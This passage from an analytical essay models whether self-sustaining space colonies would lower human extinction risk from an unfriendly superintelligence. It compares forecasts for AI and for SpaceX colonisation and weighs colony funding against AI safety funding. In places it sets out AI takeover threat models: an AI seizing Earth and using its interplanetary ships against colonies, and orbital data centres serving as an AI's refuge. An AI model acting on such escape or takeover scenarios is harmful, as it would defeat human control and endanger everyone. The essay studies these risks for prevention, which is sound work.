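The figures for ten worlds are slightly lower than the earlier ones for a friendly AI that stops only some of its rivals. In the earlier version, the AI had a separate 50% chance of stopping each of nine later projects, which left a danger of 43%. When a single 50% chance decides all nine cases together, the danger is 38%. This all-or-nothing version is more realistic if success depends on a general fact, such as whether space favours attack, while the earlier one is more realistic if success depends on local accidents, such as whether a guard notices a particular laboratory.

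### The positions side by side

Earth alone has a danger of 10% in every row.

| Position | Assumptions | Danger with two worlds | Danger with ten worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonies are back-ups | t = 0, 10% risk on each world | 1% | Practically zero |
| An unfriendly AI might or might not reach them | t = 0.5, 10% risk on each world | 10% | 33% |
| More settlements mean more chances of disaster | t = 1, 10% risk on each world | 19% | 65% |
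| Only total research matters, and an unfriendly AI nearly always reaches other worlds | t = 0.95, 10% risk shared by all worlds | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Only total research matters, and an unfriendly AI always reaches other worlds | t = 1, 10% risk shared by all worlds | 10% | 10% |
| The first AI usually decides | t = 1, s = 0.9, q = 0.9 | 10.9% | 15.5% |
| The first AI always decides | t = 1, s = 1, q = 0.9 | 10% | 10% |

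The common argument that colonies would make no difference because an unfriendly AI would follow the colonists needs a further assumption, since t is also 1 in the row with the worst figures. Either the colonists must add nothing to the total risk, or the first superintelligence must decide the matter for everybody. Otherwise, colonies that can't protect anyone still add to the danger, because they might build an unfriendly AI of their own.

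The sceptics need even more assumptions. For colonies to raise the danger substantially, an unfriendly AI must be able to reach the other worlds, the colonies must add substantial risks of their own, and the first superintelligence must be unable to stop the rest (unless colonies also make its builders careless). People who think colonies will come too late expect n to still be 1 when superintelligence arrives, in which case all the rows give 10%.

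### What the model leaves out

Real worlds would not be equally risky. If Earth's risk is 10% and the colony's is 2%, as in the example near the start, the break-even value of t rises from 0.5 to about 0.84. If a colony of a million people adds risk only in proportion to its population, the break-even value is above 0.999. An early Mars colony would then raise the danger only if an unfriendly AI were practically certain to reach other worlds. But a small colony with all of Earth's research and plenty of chips could add risk far out of proportion to its population.

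The model also counts only complete extinction. Suppose two worlds have equal populations and a 10% risk each, and t is 0.3. The danger of extinction falls from 10% to 6.4%, but each person's own risk of being killed rises from 10% to 12.7%, because an unfriendly AI can now also arrive from the other world. In this version of the model, adding a second world never makes the average person safer, even when it makes extinction less likely.

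The model also omits resettlement. *Mitigating x-risk through modularity* combines resettlement with isolation, which keeps a disaster in one part of a civilisation from affecting the others but doesn't make any single disaster less likely.

In the model, isolation lowers t, not p. If p = 0.1 and t = 0.9, the danger with two worlds is 17.2%. Halving p reduces it to 8.8%, and halving t is nearly as effective, reducing it to 9.1%. With ten worlds and the same starting values, the danger is 59%, and halving t reduces it more (to 29%) than halving p does (to 36%). Isolation therefore becomes more valuable as the number of worlds grows. Any benefit from resettlement would add to these reductions.

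The model also leaves out timing. In it, all the worlds already exist and face one period of risk together, whereas real colonies would start at different times and might face the same risk again every century.

### Arepo's calculators

Published calculators cover timing and recovery in much more detail, but AI in less. *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* (Arepo, 2023) revises a model in which a civilisation moves between stages of development. One stage is a "time of perils", when people can build weapons capable of ruining civilisation. The revision separates the present time of perils from any that would follow a collapse, because people rebuilding on an already mined planet might have different prospects.

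Arepo later turned these ideas into two calculators. The user estimates the chance of moving from each stage to every other, such as from the present to a preindustrial world or to self-sustaining settlements on at least two planets. The calculators then compute the chance that humanity eventually becomes interstellar, allowing for several collapses and recoveries.

| Estimate | Chance of becoming interstellar from today | Chance once humanity is on two planets |
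|---|---|---|
| Arepo's early estimate | 52% | 78% |
| Arepo's pessimistic scenario | 38% | 57% |
| Arepo's optimistic scenario | 70% | 72% |
| David Denkenberger | 62% | 73% |

Arepo openly says that the inputs are guesses. The gap between the columns also overstates how much protection a colony gives, because a civilisation that has settled a second planet has already survived long enough to do so and built much of the technology it needs to go further. Its chances would be better even if the colony itself protected nobody.

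In the more detailed calculator, the risk of extinction falls by a fixed proportion with each new settlement until it reaches a minimum. Much like t, this minimum represents dangers that extra worlds can't remove. A user who thinks that spreading to more planets would make people more likely to destroy each other can make the risk of losing settlements rise as settlements are added. But the calculators don't directly cover what happens after a civilisation becomes interstellar, including the fear that a galaxy full of worlds will sooner or later produce an AI that destroys them all. Arepo suggests that users worried about this combine the result with a separate estimate of whether an interstellar civilisation would be safe, or adjust the code so that a civilisation needs many planets before it is likely to count as interstellar.

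The first release also does not treat AI separately. Arepo thinks that nuclear or biological weapons could threaten a civilisation repeatedly, whereas a highly capable AI will, soon after it is built, either kill everyone, make humanity safe or turn out to be just another powerful tool. This view is close to assuming that s is 1. Users who want to include AI have to do so by hand, for example by raising the risk of extinction in the early years on two planets.

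In a comment under Rendall's post, Arepo defended optimism about colonies by arguing that if some AI can always destroy all life, nothing will protect us, so people might as well plan for the cases in which civilisation can become stable. This is right if total research is fixed, because colonies then do no harm even when t is 1. But if each world adds a full-sized risk of its own, a second world raises safety by nine percentage points when t is 0 and lowers it by the same amount when t is 1, so planning only for the hopeful case would ignore that loss.

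## Which comes first, superintelligence or self-sustaining colonies

The calculations with two or more worlds all assume that the colonies can already survive alone when somebody builds the first superintelligence. If they can't, Earth is in effect the only world, because an outpost on Mars would die out once its supplies ran out.

If the first superintelligence were friendly, people could settle other planets afterwards, probably much faster than they could today. But that AI, or whoever controlled it, would strongly influence who went and what they could build. The new colonies might be a refuge from a later AI, though not from the first one. If the first superintelligence neither killed everyone nor stopped its rivals, each new colony could build its own, and the worry about extra attempts would return.

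If self-sustaining colonies come first, the arguments about backups, separate attempts and races between worlds apply in full. So anyone confident about the order can ignore much of the rest of the dispute.

### How close superintelligence is

By December 2026 the best AI systems could often finish programming tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). These systems still weren't superintelligent, since none was far ahead of the best humans at nearly everything.

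Superintelligence could arrive much sooner if AI became able to do AI research without human help. Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, which makes their results hard to interpret. The test suggests that AI couldn't yet replace good researchers, though it covered only one problem.

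Forecasts of AI progress differ by decades. Burleigh (2025), in *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years*, reported that Hassabis thought DeepMind might create artificial general intelligence in five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Many people at AI companies also expect rapid progress. In surveys that Anthropic published in *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The staff know the technology well, but people who expected little from AI would be less likely to work there.

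The Forecasting Research Institute got much later dates from an outside panel in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of predictions, said 2047.

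These dates leave out the possibility that the milestone takes more than a century to reach, so the panel's full forecast would be somewhat later. The milestone also falls short of superintelligence, which could follow within months or take many more years. But the panel answered in April and May, before AI's most impressive mathematical results, and some members might give earlier dates now.

### How close self-sustaining colonies are

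SpaceX's plans for Mars rely on Starship, a very large reusable rocket. Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026 and released a batch of Starlink internet satellites, but SpaceX cut the flight short for safety, according to Scripps News' *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026). Musk had unveiled the plans for it ten years earlier. Jones (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, noted that it still had to demonstrate major capabilities before it could complete missions to the Moon or Mars.

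One of them is refuelling in orbit, since a Starship burns most of its fuel getting there. NASA intends to land astronauts on the Moon with its Artemis IV mission, perhaps using Starship as the lander. *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need* (Dinner, 2026) reported that the lander would have to refuel in two separate orbits, and that nobody knows how many tanker flights this would take.

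Musk's dates for reaching the Moon and Mars have slipped, and the date for Mars moved back by about five years between July and December 2026 alone. In July, Musk planned to launch the first cargo to both before the end of the year, with robots building the infrastructure before people arrived, according to *Elon Musk acelera el plan de SpaceX para colonizar Marte* (Valdez, 2026). By December, he expected a Moon landing in late 2028 and hoped for an uncrewed Mars landing in five or six years, according to Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026).

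SpaceX has also shifted its focus from Mars to the Moon. Musk said in February that this was because a city on the Moon might take less than ten years to build, whereas one on Mars would take more than 20. But a lunar city would offer less protection from AI. The Moon is only three days away, so an AI on Earth could reach it far more easily than Mars. The Moon also has very little of the carbon and nitrogen that farms need, so a city there would be harder to sustain without Earth.

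A city is not necessarily self-sustaining. Estimates of the population needed range from a few thousand to Musk's million. At Turyshev's rate of about 1.8 tonnes of equipment per resident per year, a million people would need 1.8 million tonnes a year. If each Starship carried 100 tonnes, that would take 18,000 landings a year, or 39,000 in every launch window. Local factories that made 99% of the equipment by weight would reduce this to 390 ships per window, but the remaining 1% would include things like computer chips, which are the hardest to make and whose shortage could most easily cause the colony to fail.

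Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*, cites an estimate by the investment firm ARK Invest that SpaceX's launch costs have fallen by 95% since 2008, to about $1,000 per kilogram. At that price, lifting 1.8 million tonnes into Earth orbit each year would cost $1.8 trillion, and sending it on to Mars would cost more. A colony of 5,000 people would need only 90 landings a year, and lifting that cargo into Earth orbit would cost about $9 billion a year. That is affordable, but 5,000 people would struggle to make everything that a modern economy makes.

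### Computers in orbit before people

Companies are likely to put a lot of computing power in space before anyone lives there permanently. On 1 October 2026, Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite carrying four AI chips to test how well they withstand radiation and extreme temperatures. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Google runs the chips for only 15 minutes at a time because they then have to cool down. Jeff Bezos's space company, Blue Origin, has proposed a network of 51,600 satellites.

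SpaceX's plan is far larger. In November America's Federal Communications Commission allowed the company to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Each would be 70 to 75 metres long and orbit between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). The deadlines are November 2033 for the first satellite and November 2040 for the whole network (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*). Musk hopes to start in 2027 and eventually launch up to 100 gigawatts of computing a year, about a hundred times the power of the largest data centre on Earth.

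Others doubt this will happen soon. Kiplinger's *Orbital Data Centers Are About To Be Put to the Test* predicts that the technology will have trouble getting beyond niche uses even after a decade or more. Cooling is difficult without air, and the chips would need replacing about every five years. Google thinks launches might become cheap enough by 2035, but only if Starship flies nearly 200 times a year with full loads.

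Even a million of these satellites would not be a colony, because no people would live on them. Companies on Earth would control them, so they would not be independent efforts to build AI. They would also be a bad hiding place for an AI that had lost its allies on the ground, because its computers would gradually fail unless it could make spare parts. But satellites would be harder to inspect or disconnect by hand than a building, so governments would need a reliable way to switch them off from the ground.

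The bigger problem for colonists is that the ships used to build a colony could also be used to attack it. Colonies are most useful against an AI that can't yet leave Earth. But a planet that had spent decades supplying a million people on Mars would have thousands of interplanetary ships and the factories that make them. An AI that took over Earth after that could use them, unless the takeover destroyed them. So by the time a large colony could survive without Earth, an AI on Earth would probably have little trouble reaching it.

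Orbital computing could also help colonies arrive sooner. Kiplinger describes it as the only payload that could come close to creating enough demand for the hourly Starship launches Musk wants. SpaceX's AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, overtaking Starlink's, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). People who invest in SpaceX to help settle Mars are therefore also paying for AI, and they may be speeding up both.

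More launches could also hinder colonization. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports concerns about collisions between satellites, and enough debris in low orbit would make it harder to send anything to Mars.

### Comparing the forecasts

The order of the dates below is informative, even though they come from people with different incentives and some of the events are better defined than others. The last date is a median from the forecasting site Metaculus that Jordan Stone cited in 2025.

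| Event | Forecast date | Who made the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX launches its first orbital data centres | 2027 | Musk |
| Starship lands on the Moon | Late 2028 | Musk |
| Artificial general intelligence | 2030 to 2035 | Hassabis |
| Starship lands on Mars without a crew | 2031 or 2032 | Musk |
| A city on the Moon | By about 2036 | Musk |
| A city on Mars | After 2046 | Musk |
| AI outperforms top professionals in all mainly non-physical work | 2047 or 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute's panel |
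| First interstellar mission | 2248 | Metaculus |

Musk's forecast for Mars is about as optimistic as any, and the panel's forecast for AI is fairly cautious. Even if both are right, AI that can do nearly all desk work will arrive at about the same time as the first city on Mars, which may still need supplies from Earth. Anyone who expects a self-sustaining colony first has to be more optimistic than Musk about space or more sceptical than the panel about AI. Garrett also thought that AI was outpacing space travel.

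A median is only the middle of a forecast, so colonies could still come first. Suppose that superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in any given year, provided that it hasn't arrived already. If the median date is M years away, the chance that nobody has built it after D years is

2^(−D/M).

| Median date for superintelligence | Chance that a colony is first if it needs 30 years | 50 years | 100 years |
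|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years away | 12.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 24 years away | 42% | 24% | 5.6% |
| 50 years away | 66% | 50% | 25% |
| 100 years away | 81% | 71% | 50% |

The 24-year row uses the median expert's date of 2050, even though the panel's milestone is easier than superintelligence. The formula also assumes a constant yearly chance, which is unrealistic. If today's enormous spending on AI doesn't produce a superintelligence within about 15 years, the problem is probably harder than it looks, and colonists would have more time than the formula implies.

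The formula gives much lower odds that colonies around other stars will come before superintelligence. If the median arrival date for superintelligence is 24 years away, the chance that nobody will have built one by 2248 is only about 1 in 600, and the first interstellar mission might not carry people.

### If AI development slows for decades

A long slowdown in AI would give colonies their best chance of coming first, but most delays under discussion are too short. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that developers should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Even the imaginary treaty in *AI 2040* delays superintelligence by 14 years, and that delay would end before Musk's city on Mars could be finished.

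The cause of the slowdown matters as well. An economic collapse or a war that stopped the supply of chips would probably stop the rockets too. A treaty to slow AI would not restrict rockets, but it might remove much of the demand for launching them. SpaceX has warned investors that if AI grows much more slowly, data centres on Earth may meet all future computing needs. Launch prices would then fall more slowly, and supplying colonies would take longer.

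Researchers might also keep finding methods that need less computing during a slowdown. If the computing needed to build a superintelligence halved every two years, after 30 years a project would need only about 1/33,000 as much as at the start. The first self-sustaining colony might then appear just when a small settlement had enough computers to build a superintelligence, so the refuge could also break the treaty.

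Anyone who expects a slowdown of 50 years or more therefore has a real reason to fund colonies, and to work out before the colonists leave who will have authority over their AI. Anyone who expects a pause of a few months or years has hardly any more reason to fund colonies than if they expected no pause.

### If AI makes colonisation fast

In the interview that Burleigh described, Hassabis predicted that, if all went well, artificial general intelligence would help people begin to "colonize the galaxy" in 2030. That date looks far too early, but AI could greatly speed up settlement by designing better life-support systems and running factories on Mars before any settlers arrived.

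Suppose, with invented numbers, that robots start with 1,000 tonnes of machinery on Mars and that a colony of a million people needs 100 tonnes per person. The machinery has to double about 17 times. That takes about 17 years if it doubles once a year, or a little over four years if it doubles every three months. The colony is ready in time only if AI can run such an industry at least that long before it becomes superintelligent.

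Self-sustaining colonies could come first if robots improve quickly and progress towards superintelligence is slow. But robots that can maintain a chemical plant on Mars may well come later than AI that can do office work, which is one reason the panel's question covered only jobs that are mainly non-physical. An AI that became superintelligent and then solved robotics would make colonies easy to build, but they would come too late to protect anyone from that AI.

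A colony built this way would also depend on AI for power and air, and would share any fault in software from Earth. The colonists could use different software, but they would lose much of the speed that made the colony possible.

The prospect of rapid colonisation by AI gives funders a reason to wait. A friendly AI can build colonies later for a fraction of today's cost. If the AI turns out to be unfriendly soon after it becomes able to colonise rapidly, a few billion dollars spent on Mars in the 2020s would probably not have produced a self-sufficient colony by then.

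### If slow ships leave early

Some people might try to escape by leaving for another star before anyone builds a superintelligence. At 1% of the speed of light, which is far faster than any present spacecraft, they would take about 420 years to reach Proxima Centauri. Probes that left Earth a century after them at half the speed of light would overtake them about a quarter of the way there.

The travellers would also need almost everything a self-sustaining colony needs, but would have no planet to mine. People who could build such a ship could almost certainly build an independent colony in the solar system first, and more cheaply. The ship has an advantage only if an AI would overlook a few thousand people between the stars, and building one on that assumption would be expensive.

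Settling other stars early could increase the danger to everyone else. Stone argued that a system of government able to prevent galaxy-wide disasters might have to exist before people leave. Settlers who left without one could build an AI that nobody on Earth had agreed to, unless faster ships reached them first. This makes early starships hard to justify for a funder worried about AI.

### Whether to fund colonies as protection from AI

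Let f be the chance that the money produces a self-sustaining colony before an unfriendly AI appears, and r the chance that the colony survives the AI. If p is the chance of an unfriendly AI that kills everyone on Earth, the colony lowers the danger of extinction by p × f × r. Suppose that the same money, spent on AI safety, would instead lower p by a fraction g. That reduces the danger by p × g. The colony is the better purchase only if

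f × r > g.

The size of the risk from AI cancels out of the comparison, so being very worried about AI is not in itself a reason to prefer colonies. If f and r are both 20%, the colony is better only if the same money would lower the chance of an unfriendly AI by less than 4%, for example from 10% to something above 9.6%. The hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars that a colony costs could instead pay for a great deal of safety research, inspection and diplomacy. The comparison also favors colonies, because it ignores any danger they add and counts only the survival of the species, while safety work would save the people on Earth as well.

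The best reply is that money may not buy much safety. If nobody knows how to make a superintelligence friendly and governments won't stop companies from building one, g could be close to zero, and even a poor refuge would be worth more. But people that pessimistic usually also expect superintelligence soon and doubt that anyone could hide from it, which makes f and r small too. Colonies look best to someone who thinks safety research is nearly hopeless, superintelligence is many decades away, and an unfriendly AI would have trouble reaching Mars.

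Most funders can't pay for a whole colony and could at best help one become independent a little sooner. If superintelligence is a median of 24 years away and a colony is 50 years away, finishing the colony a year earlier raises its chance of being first from 23.6% to 24.3%. With a 10% chance the AI is unfriendly and a 20% chance the colony survives it, the risk of extinction falls by about 0.014 percentage points. Delaying superintelligence by a year would improve the colony's chances by the same amount and also give safety researchers another year.

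A funder who still wants to support colonies should probably not pay for rockets, which already attract plenty of commercial money. Companies have much less reason to develop small factories that could make drugs, catalysts and chips without imports, or to find out whether children can grow up healthy in low gravity. This work would shorten the time between founding a colony and making it independent. Researchers could do much of it on Earth, where the results would also improve shelters.
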